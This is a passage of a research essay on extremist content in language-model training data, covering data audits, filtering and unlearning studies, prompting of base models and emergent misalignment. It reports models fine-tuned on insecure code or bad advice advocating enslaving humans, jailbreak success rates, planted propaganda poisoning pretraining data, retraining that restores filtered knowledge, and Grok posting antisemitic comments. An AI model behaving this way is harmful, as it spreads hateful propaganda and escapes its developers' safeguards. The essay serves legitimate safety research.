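Gehman and colleagues audited the data behind GPT-2, about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Perspective rated 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums. OpenAI's collection didn't include web addresses, so the researchers matched it against a public imitation that did. About 2.3 million documents appeared in both. Reddit users had posted at least 63,000 of these shared documents on forums that Reddit has banned or restricted, including 4,000 on a banned white nationalist forum. At least 272,000 (12%) came from news sites with low or mixed reliability ratings.

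These are minimum figures. If the other documents resembled the matched ones, about 220,000 would have links to banned or restricted forums. But people on such forums also link to ordinary news articles, often to complain about them, so this isn't a count of extremist documents.

Estimates for other collections vary with what researchers look for. *What's in the Box?* (2021) ran three hate speech detectors on a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The detectors flagged between 4.0% and 6.4% of the sites, including some pornography that mentioned violence against ethnic groups.

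In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched for extremist text in 200,000 random documents from Dolma, the English collection used to train the OLMo models. They asked a language model whether each document met any of three definitions of extremism, including Berger's. It flagged 390, and a second model also flagged 217 of them. Mattheis, a specialist on extremist speech, then read 30 texts that the models had flagged using the separate definitions. She classed ten as extremist, six as hate speech without an extremist narrative and four as news. Most of the others were partisan, violent or impossible to judge without more context.

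If a third of the 217 documents are really extremist, they make up about 0.04% of the sample. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that all of Dolma contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech. They call this a lower bound because they couldn't check for texts the models had missed. Dolma has about 3 trillion tokens, so if the extremist documents are of average length, they contain around a billion tokens, far more than the few books and manifestos CTEC used to fine-tune GPT-2.

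Nine of the ten extremist texts were right-wing, one was left-wing and none was jihadist. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that online platforms may remove jihadist material more thoroughly. But ten texts are too few to show that jihadist texts are rare among Dolma's extremist texts. If a fifth of them were jihadist, a sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time.

Propagandists may also deliberately add text to the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) warns that material they plant on other people's web pages could survive developers' filters.

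Those filters usually block web addresses or words, or apply a classifier, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most developers use simple rules that remove little harmful content. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, but leaves detectors tailored to individual harms for the future. A word list would probably miss a politely worded extremist manifesto and might delete a historian's discussion of a slur.

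### Learning about a doctrine and learning its voice

An encyclopedia entry on the invented anti-miller movement from earlier might read, "The movement claims that the millers ruined the river and wants to drive them out." A pamphlet by the movement might read, "The millers ruined the river. Drive them out!" A model can learn the doctrine from either, but only the pamphlet shows how a member writes.

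Deleting every extremist pamphlet from the training data would still leave the encyclopedia article about the movement, which describes whom it opposes, what it accuses them of and what it demands. To turn this into propaganda, the model would only have to drop the words that attribute these views to the movement, and it could learn to do that from harmless campaign leaflets on other subjects. GPT-3 made this kind of change in the QAnon test after three examples. But its training data may well have included posts by believers, so we can't tell from the test whether it could have made the change without them.

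The model would probably lose the slang, jokes and favourite stories that outsiders rarely reproduce. A few posts in the prompt might restore much of the slang, as they did in de Kock and colleagues' test of incel terms.

Some developers try to rewrite harmful text so that it keeps the facts but not the tone. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using a Google model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from /pol/, the board whose posts Kilcher used for GPT-4chan, to remove the toxicity and keep any useful knowledge. Maini and colleagues had a model turn harmful or sensitive web pages into educational ones. In one case, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

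*Beyond Safe Data* argues that even perfectly clean training data may not prevent harmful behavior, because a model can combine harmless things it has learned into something harmful. Propaganda is a plausible example, since praise for one's own group, blame for another and a call to action all occur separately in ordinary writing.

### What happened when researchers added 4chan posts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested adding toxic data instead of filtering it out. They pretrained models with about 1 billion weights, some on roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text and others on the same text plus increasing amounts of 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100, with prompts from ToxiGen, which mostly concerned minorities, and from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

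They also tried to reduce toxicity, either with a written instruction to be respectful or by steering. Steering changes the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Researchers first find a direction in those numbers that separates toxic from harmless text, then push the model the other way. This works badly if the direction overlaps with those for other concepts. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

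$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\lvert v_i\cdot v_j\rvert$$

where each *v* is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if concept *i* overlaps with no other and 1 if it coincides with one. Suppose toxicity and bluntness have an overlap of 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from bluntness, so it loses some ability to write harmless but blunt text. In a tiny artificial model, rare concepts were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of a rare concept reduced its entanglement. The researchers therefore expected 4chan posts to make toxicity easier to isolate.

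A share of 10% gave the best results. The last column shows how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Training data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, *RealToxicityPrompts* | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| With 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Filtered, with instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan and instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
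| Filtered, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the filtered model. With an instruction or steering, it became less toxic than the filtered model given the same treatment. However, the lowest toxicity scores came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 54% of its previous probability, on a geometric average. The fairest comparison is between treatments with similar losses, such as strong steering of the filtered model and medium steering of the 4chan model. There, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen and slightly more toxic on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

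The benefit also depended on the form of alignment training. Fine-tuning on example answers brought the two models to nearly the same ToxiGen score, 37.6 with 4chan and 39.3 without. A method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers reduced the scores to 27.5 with 4chan and 38.9 without.

These results support the view that training a model on toxic text can make its toxic output easier to suppress. But Li and colleagues did not compare the 4chan models with models given the same amount of extra text from a harmless forum, so some of the benefit may come from more varied data. They also tested resistance to deliberate attacks. With strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the filtered model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, more than 80% succeeded against the 4chan model and 80% against the filtered model.

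The first two rows of the table matter most to someone who downloads a pretrained model and uses it unchanged, and in those rows the filtered model is safer.

### Does filtering make a model less able to refuse?

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. This cut its chance of writing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts from 48% to 23% after harmless prompts. After toxic prompts, the chance fell from 88% but was still 59%. The additional data clearly changed what GPT-2 wrote, though the model had already been trained on plenty of toxic text.

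*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) filtered the data before training models with 1.5 billion weights. Removing toxic text made the models less likely to write it and worse at identifying it. The heaviest toxicity filter kept 61% of the data and lowered performance on general question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%. Having less data can't fully explain the drop, since a filter that removed poor writing kept 73% and raised performance by 1.2%.

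Both positions have some support, but a pretrained model that can recognise toxic text can still generate it, because it predicts the next token whether or not it classifies the text as toxic. Better recognition helps only if developers use it, for example in alignment training or in a separate output filter.

Maini and colleagues came closer to testing refusal. They varied the pretraining data, gave each model alignment training and then further training on school mathematics, and measured how often it answered harmful requests. The mathematics training had weakened their ordinary model's refusals.

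| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents plus educational rewrites | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags on unsafe text | 8.4% |

The main evidence that filtering can backfire is the rise from 38.8% to 43.8%, a small difference between single models. If the researchers had used 500 requests, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. Training on only the safest documents also removes useful facts and variety. The result is better evidence that filtering alone didn't help than that it did harm.

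The later improvements are much larger and came from adding text to the training data. By the final step, that data included unsafe passages with a special tag inserted into them, so the model with the best result had been trained on harmful writing. The researchers could also use the tag while the model generated text, by discarding continuations likely to lead to it, but anyone running a downloaded copy could skip that step.

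*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern for texts about AI systems. Adding synthetic texts that portray AI positively improved the models' behavior, and filtering out existing discussion of AI improved it only marginally further.

### Deleting technical knowledge

Filtering has had more success with specialised science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining because they contained terms associated with dangerous biology. The researchers then tested the models with exam questions on related but less hazardous science.

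The filtered models did no better than guessing on the stricter version of the exam, with no apparent loss of general ability. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text did not bring their knowledge up to the unfiltered model's level. They resisted such training for 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that others had added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred.

The unfiltered model didn't have much knowledge to remove, though. It scored only 36% on the stricter exam, where guessing would give about 25%. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions whether missing information is the only reason the filtered models were hard to retrain.

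Two later studies removed medical text from the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest filtered models performed like unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute on medicine. Alignment training on medical subjects still worked for the filtered models, which counts against the idea that a model must know a subject well before it can learn how to respond to it.

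*DETER* (2026) is less encouraging. Its largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, of further training on medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model had.

That is about 1/3,000 of the amount of text that failed to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different models and subjects, but the difference in what they measured probably explains more of the gap. A model can predict medical papers much better once it has picked up their vocabulary and style, while answering an exam question requires a particular fact. If so, further training restores a genre's style much faster than its factual content.

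### Is propaganda more like toxicity or like biology?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as being toxic or complying with harmful requests, which require no special facts. This would explain most of the earlier results. To test the idea, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered one was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning and substantially easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Both models were small, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviors.

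A model can't deduce QAnon's particular prophecies or the quarrels between two neo-Nazi groups from general principles, so filtering extremist text out of its training data could plausibly make it vague or wrong about them. Long texts that have to agree with an obscure doctrine would suffer most. But a short post that blames a minority for a familiar problem needs almost no special knowledge, and the web is full of ordinary political writing to imitate.

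A propagandist can also use the prompt to supply information missing from the training data, such as a description of a doctrine or a few sample posts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model would still have to turn the propagandist's material into persuasive text, and none of these experiments tested whether filtering would weaken its ability to do so.

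Retraining would probably be easier too. O'Brien and colleagues thought that getting good training data might be the main obstacle for someone trying to restore dangerous biological knowledge, because the collection and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make. An extremist group already has its own magazines, speeches and forum posts. If the group's style returns as quickly as that of medical papers did in *DETER*, one book's worth of that text might be enough.

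## Does the output show a leaning in the model, or only that it continues its prompt?

If a sufficiently capable language model avoided extremist propaganda without anyone having trained it to, it would be safe by default. The studies of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4chan suggest an argument against expecting this:

1. The models wrote fluent text.
2. They had little or no alignment training.
3. They wrote extremist propaganda.
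4. So fluency doesn't make a model avoid extremist propaganda.

The argument has fewer cases than it seems to, but it needs only one, because a single exception refutes a claim about all fluent models.

GPT-3 was fluent, at least in English, and GPT-2 less so. None of the models had alignment training, but CTEC, Kilcher and the team behind the expert survey all fine-tuned theirs on extremist text, so their results are weak evidence about fluency alone. The main evidence about that comes from McGuffie and Newhouse, who prompted GPT-3 in 2020.

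It is debatable whether GPT-3 wrote extremist propaganda. Its QAnon answers accused people of terrible crimes but didn't call for action against them, and it may not have written the most violent manifesto in the paper. Still, a model that avoided propaganda would presumably also avoid writing hateful posts in the voices of neo-Nazi forum members, and GPT-3 wrote them on the first or second attempt. The argument still holds, but it depends on one small study.

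Its conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because "avoid" can mean that a model declines to continue extremist text, or only that it never introduces such text itself. GPT-3 failed to avoid propaganda in the first sense, but it mostly answered soberly when McGuffie and Newhouse asked it plain questions.

### How capable is "sufficiently capable"?

Someone who believes in safety by default could reply that GPT-3 wasn't capable enough. It invented a parliamentary career for a mercenary commander, so perhaps it also didn't understand what was wrong with the posts it wrote. A result from 2020 can't rule out that much stronger models behave differently. But anyone who makes this reply needs a reason to expect more capable models to avoid such content, or they could explain away any result in the same way. Anthropic's red-teaming study found no trend toward avoidance as its plain chatbots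 increased in size.

Pretraining doesn't supply a reason either. Take a word in a manifesto that an ideal predictor would give a probability of 50%. If a model that avoids extremism gives it only 1%, its loss on that word is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 3.9$$

Training therefore penalizes avoidance wherever the data contains such a text, but only weakly. If extremist documents made up 0.04% of the data, as in the Dolma sample, and every word in them added this much loss, the average loss would rise by only about 0.0016. The models that Li, Chen and colleagues pretrained on filtered web text had a loss of 2.60, so nobody would notice the difference.

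A pretrained model could therefore predict web text extremely well and still be bad at continuing manifestos. A highly capable model could also avoid continuing them, but something other than better prediction would have to cause that.

### A voice for every author

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that we should think of a chatbot's output as role play. The prompt implies a character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. They credit a writer called Janus with the related 2022 idea that a language model is a simulator that can produce any number of characters.

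They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks with it, while a language model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever having picked an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

The same reasoning applies to opinions. GPT-3 answered as a QAnon believer after three examples in a believer's voice, but more like a reporter after plain questions. Shanahan and colleagues would not call either of these its real view, because in their words a pretrained model has no "true authentic voice". They also argue that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets an aligned chatbot to produce abuse, shows that the model can play a disagreeable character, not that it has a hidden agenda.

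Even if this view is right, the risk of propaganda remains. A model with no stance has none against extremism, so nothing reliably makes it decline when the prompt implies an extremist author. Shanahan and colleagues themselves expect that a chatbot relying on a prompt alone is liable to write toxic text.

A model without opinions can still have a leaning in a weaker sense, by producing some outputs more often than others. GPT-3 wrote violent completions far more often for Muslims than for Christians when the prompts differed only in the religion. It presumably learned this from its training data, so leaning and imitation are compatible explanations here. Changing the data can change such tendencies substantially. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding texts that portray AI positively cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect persisted after later training.

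A test for a leaning has to check whether a model given a neutral prompt writes extremist text more often than the prompt warrants, or whether it follows extremist examples more readily than other examples.

### Careful answers without alignment training

The best evidence for safety by default comes from pretrained models that behave responsibly. GPT-3's sober answers about QAnon are one example, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) provides a more systematic one.

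Researchers gave pretrained models a prompt called URIAL, which describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and then gives a few example answers in a polite, structured style. They had ChatGPT rate the safety of the models' answers to 200 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The request in a plain template | 1.57 | 1.50 |
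| Ordinary examples | 1.97 | not reported |
| URIAL with one example | not reported | 4.88 |
| URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.96 |
| URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | not reported |
| The request, after alignment training | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The larger pretrained model went from nearly the worst possible score to nearly the best without any change to its weights. A pretrained Mistral model with three URIAL examples scored 4.92, higher than the 4.75 of Mistral's own aligned version. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that the pretraining data of the smaller Llama 2 ended in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, so imitation of ChatGPT probably doesn't explain the Llama results.

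In the version with one example, the example was about renewable energy, so it didn't show the model how to handle a harmful request. The description of the assistant, or the polite tone of the example, was enough for the model to write as a character who wouldn't help with such a request.

Lin and colleagues also compared pretrained and aligned models token by token. For 77.7% of the tokens in an aligned Llama 2's answers, the pretrained version would have ranked the same token first. The largest differences were in style and in words such as "However" and "cannot". They take this as evidence that alignment training is fairly superficial. But an answer that begins with "I cannot" will probably end as a refusal, so changing 5–7% of the tokens could make the difference between a refusal and a finished leaflet.

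These results also show how easily somebody could steer the same models the other way. URIAL's example about energy led to careful answers about crime, and the QAnon examples led GPT-3 to give conspiratorial answers about vaccines, a topic the examples hadn't mentioned. In both cases a few examples established a character, and the model took on the character's other attitudes too. A propagandist can leave out the URIAL prompt or replace it with his own. Without the URIAL prompt, the larger Llama 2 scored 1.50, which would mean only one safe answer in eight if every answer had scored either 1 or 5.

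Researchers can also steer refusal by changing a model's internal activity. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, adding a particular pattern to this activity made three pretrained models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing the pattern from two of them, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, nearly eliminated refusals. These two models had learned something like refusal in pretraining, but researchers could strengthen or suppress it. Readers of the post pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's data and that Qwen's makers may have included synthetic text, so the two models are imperfect examples of ordinary pretraining.

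Alignment training can make a character much harder to displace. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had simulated users ask current assistants about Nazism. Some users were neutral, while others thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. The assistants condemned Nazism to both, and no assistant's average score differed between the two kinds of user by more than 0.27 on a scale where 10 was the strongest condemnation. A single sympathetic remark puts less pressure on a model than a page of examples, but the assistants also held their position under repeated pressure.

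### Bad advice and world domination

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models, including GPT-4o, to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and some advocated enslaving humans. This behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment, looks more like a hidden leaning than a continuation of the prompt.

Betley and colleagues' model differs from GPT-4chan, which produced racist posts after training on racist posts, because its training data contained no political opinions. It also differs from a jailbroken model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model like Betley and colleagues' may still refuse direct harmful requests while volunteering malicious views in answers to open questions. It might therefore refuse to write a propaganda leaflet but give hostile political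 opinions to someone who hadn't asked for them.

Others have reproduced the effect with many kinds of data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after fine-tuning on good answers in the same fields. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in all four model families it tested, including two large Qwen models. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier test in which insecure code produced no misalignment in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights.

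Vetter and colleagues used questions known to bring out this behavior, so their rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The rates also don't count extremism. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, define misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. One of their models, trained on incorrect car maintenance advice, recommended robbing a bank to someone who needed money. This advice is dangerous but not ideological. A call for AI systems to enslave humans comes closer to Berger's definition of extremism, since it sets one group against another and demands hostile action, but it isn't the doctrine of any existing movement.

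These experiments began with models that had already had alignment training. Some of the papers use "base model" to mean only the model before their own fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues came somewhat closer to a pretrained model by using a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse. Before the experiment, it scored 7% for misalignment, all in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, and safety training made little difference to the result.

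In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded pretrained models' internal activity as they processed each evaluation question. This activity could predict how well aligned the answer would be after narrow fine-tuning of the instruction-trained version. The pretrained models therefore already contained some information about which questions were likely to draw misaligned answers after fine-tuning. But predicting another model's answers doesn't establish how often the pretrained model would give malicious ones itself.

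### A stored persona or a new disposition?

Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on bad advice brings out a malicious character that the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o malicious, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

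The developers don't publish their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents from an open collection to find where such features come from. The documents that activated the features most strongly contained villains, domination and other harmful uses of power. In one model, one feature produced declarations of world rule and another produced rhetoric for mobilising the masses, which is about as close as this research comes to propaganda.

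But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A model may learn the character from villains in its pretraining data, but further training on text about villains apparently isn't enough to make it answer as one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. A model that was only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as by turning medical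 advice into computer code, weakened the effect by 52.5% on average.

The correlation is probably lower for single questions, because the researchers seem to have calculated it from the averages of groups of up to 20 questions. It is still hard to reconcile with a complete change of character, which should affect questions unlike the training data as much as similar ones. It doesn't rule out a partial change, in which the malicious character becomes more likely mainly when a question resembles the training data.

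*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives a third account, in which fine-tuning wears away alignment training and exposes what was there before. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that the models that were best aligned at first tended to deteriorate most (a correlation of −0.60), which offers some support. However, a model that starts with a high score has further to fall, and random error in the first score would by itself produce part of this correlation. The helpful-only GPT-4o is also a problem for this account because it had no safety training to lose, although it could have lost the helpful manner that OpenAI had taught it.

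*Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports that in one of Betley and colleagues' controls, insecure code had no such effect when the training data presented it as educational. The code had the same flaws, but without the educational framing, its author could have been a malicious programmer hiding them in a customer's software. The model seems to have learned what kind of author would write the data, much as GPT-3 did from its examples, except that fine-tuning stored the result in the weights.

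The malicious material probably comes from pretraining, while the model's tendency to use it is new. Treating the malicious answers as the model's real views would be a mistake, especially since further training can easily reverse them, though perhaps not completely. Wang and colleagues' model trained on insecure code became aligned again after only 120 examples of secure code, apart from one ambiguous answer. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of good behavior, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. But when instructions about coding preceded the questions, the model again gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

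### Grok's 16 hours

A change in instructions can be enough to change a chatbot's output, even in a product with millions of readers. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had just added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

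xAI blamed an update on 7 July that accidentally gave Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. In a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company said that the update made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users and was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, users' posts had much the same effect as the slanted examples in the QAnon test.

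xAI had an obvious interest in blaming the instructions. The Decoder was sceptical, pointing out that the company discloses little about Grok's training data, so outsiders can't check whether the model also contributed. A different model might have followed the same instructions without praising anybody. In the 2026 test about Nazism, Grok gave the sympathetic users the strongest possible condemnation of it every time.

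### An experiment that could tell them apart

Nobody seems to have published a test that separates leaning from imitation in a pretrained model. For each doctrine, such a test would need one set of examples that supports it, one that opposes it and one that is neutral. The sets should match in length and format and reveal their writers' views about equally clearly. Researchers would then ask the same neutral questions after each set, starting a new text for every question so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

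Researchers should invent some of the doctrines, like the movement against millers. A model can't have learned to favour or oppose a movement that never existed, so its answers would show how strongly it follows examples in general. For real movements, researchers could also change only the enemy group, to test whether the model follows hostility towards some groups more readily than towards others.

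Raters who know the doctrines should judge the answers without knowing which examples the model received, but they need to see the question. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that many assistants eventually answered a question about whether Nazism was evil with a bare "Yes". Scoring these answers out of context lowered the average for neutral users to 8.2 for Gemma and 8.8 for Grok, instead of 10.

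Comparing the results takes some care. Suppose that after neutral examples, 1% of the answers support a doctrine and 90% reject it. Supporting examples raise the support to 50%, and opposing examples raise the rejection to 99.9%. The supporting examples seem far more powerful, with a gain of 49 percentage points against 9.9, but rejection had only ten points left to gain. A fairer measure of the pull of a set of examples is the change in log odds:

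$$\text{pull}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}}{1-p_{\text{neutral}}}$$

This gives 4.6 for the supporting examples and 4.7 for the opposing ones, so the model would be following both about equally, as the imitation view predicts. A clearly larger effect from the supporting examples would be evidence that the model leans towards the doctrine. A high rate of support after neutral examples would also be evidence, although it could simply reflect how often people support the doctrine in the training data.

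Such a test needs many outputs. With 1,000 answers, a rejection rate of 99.9% means that only one answer failed to reject the doctrine, so the standard error of the log odds is about 1. Fewer or milder examples would work better because they would keep the rates well away from 0% and 100%. Researchers could then repeat the test on an aligned version of the same model. The supporting examples should shift that model's answers much less than the opposing ones do, and the size of the gap would measure the leaning against extremism that alignment training had added.
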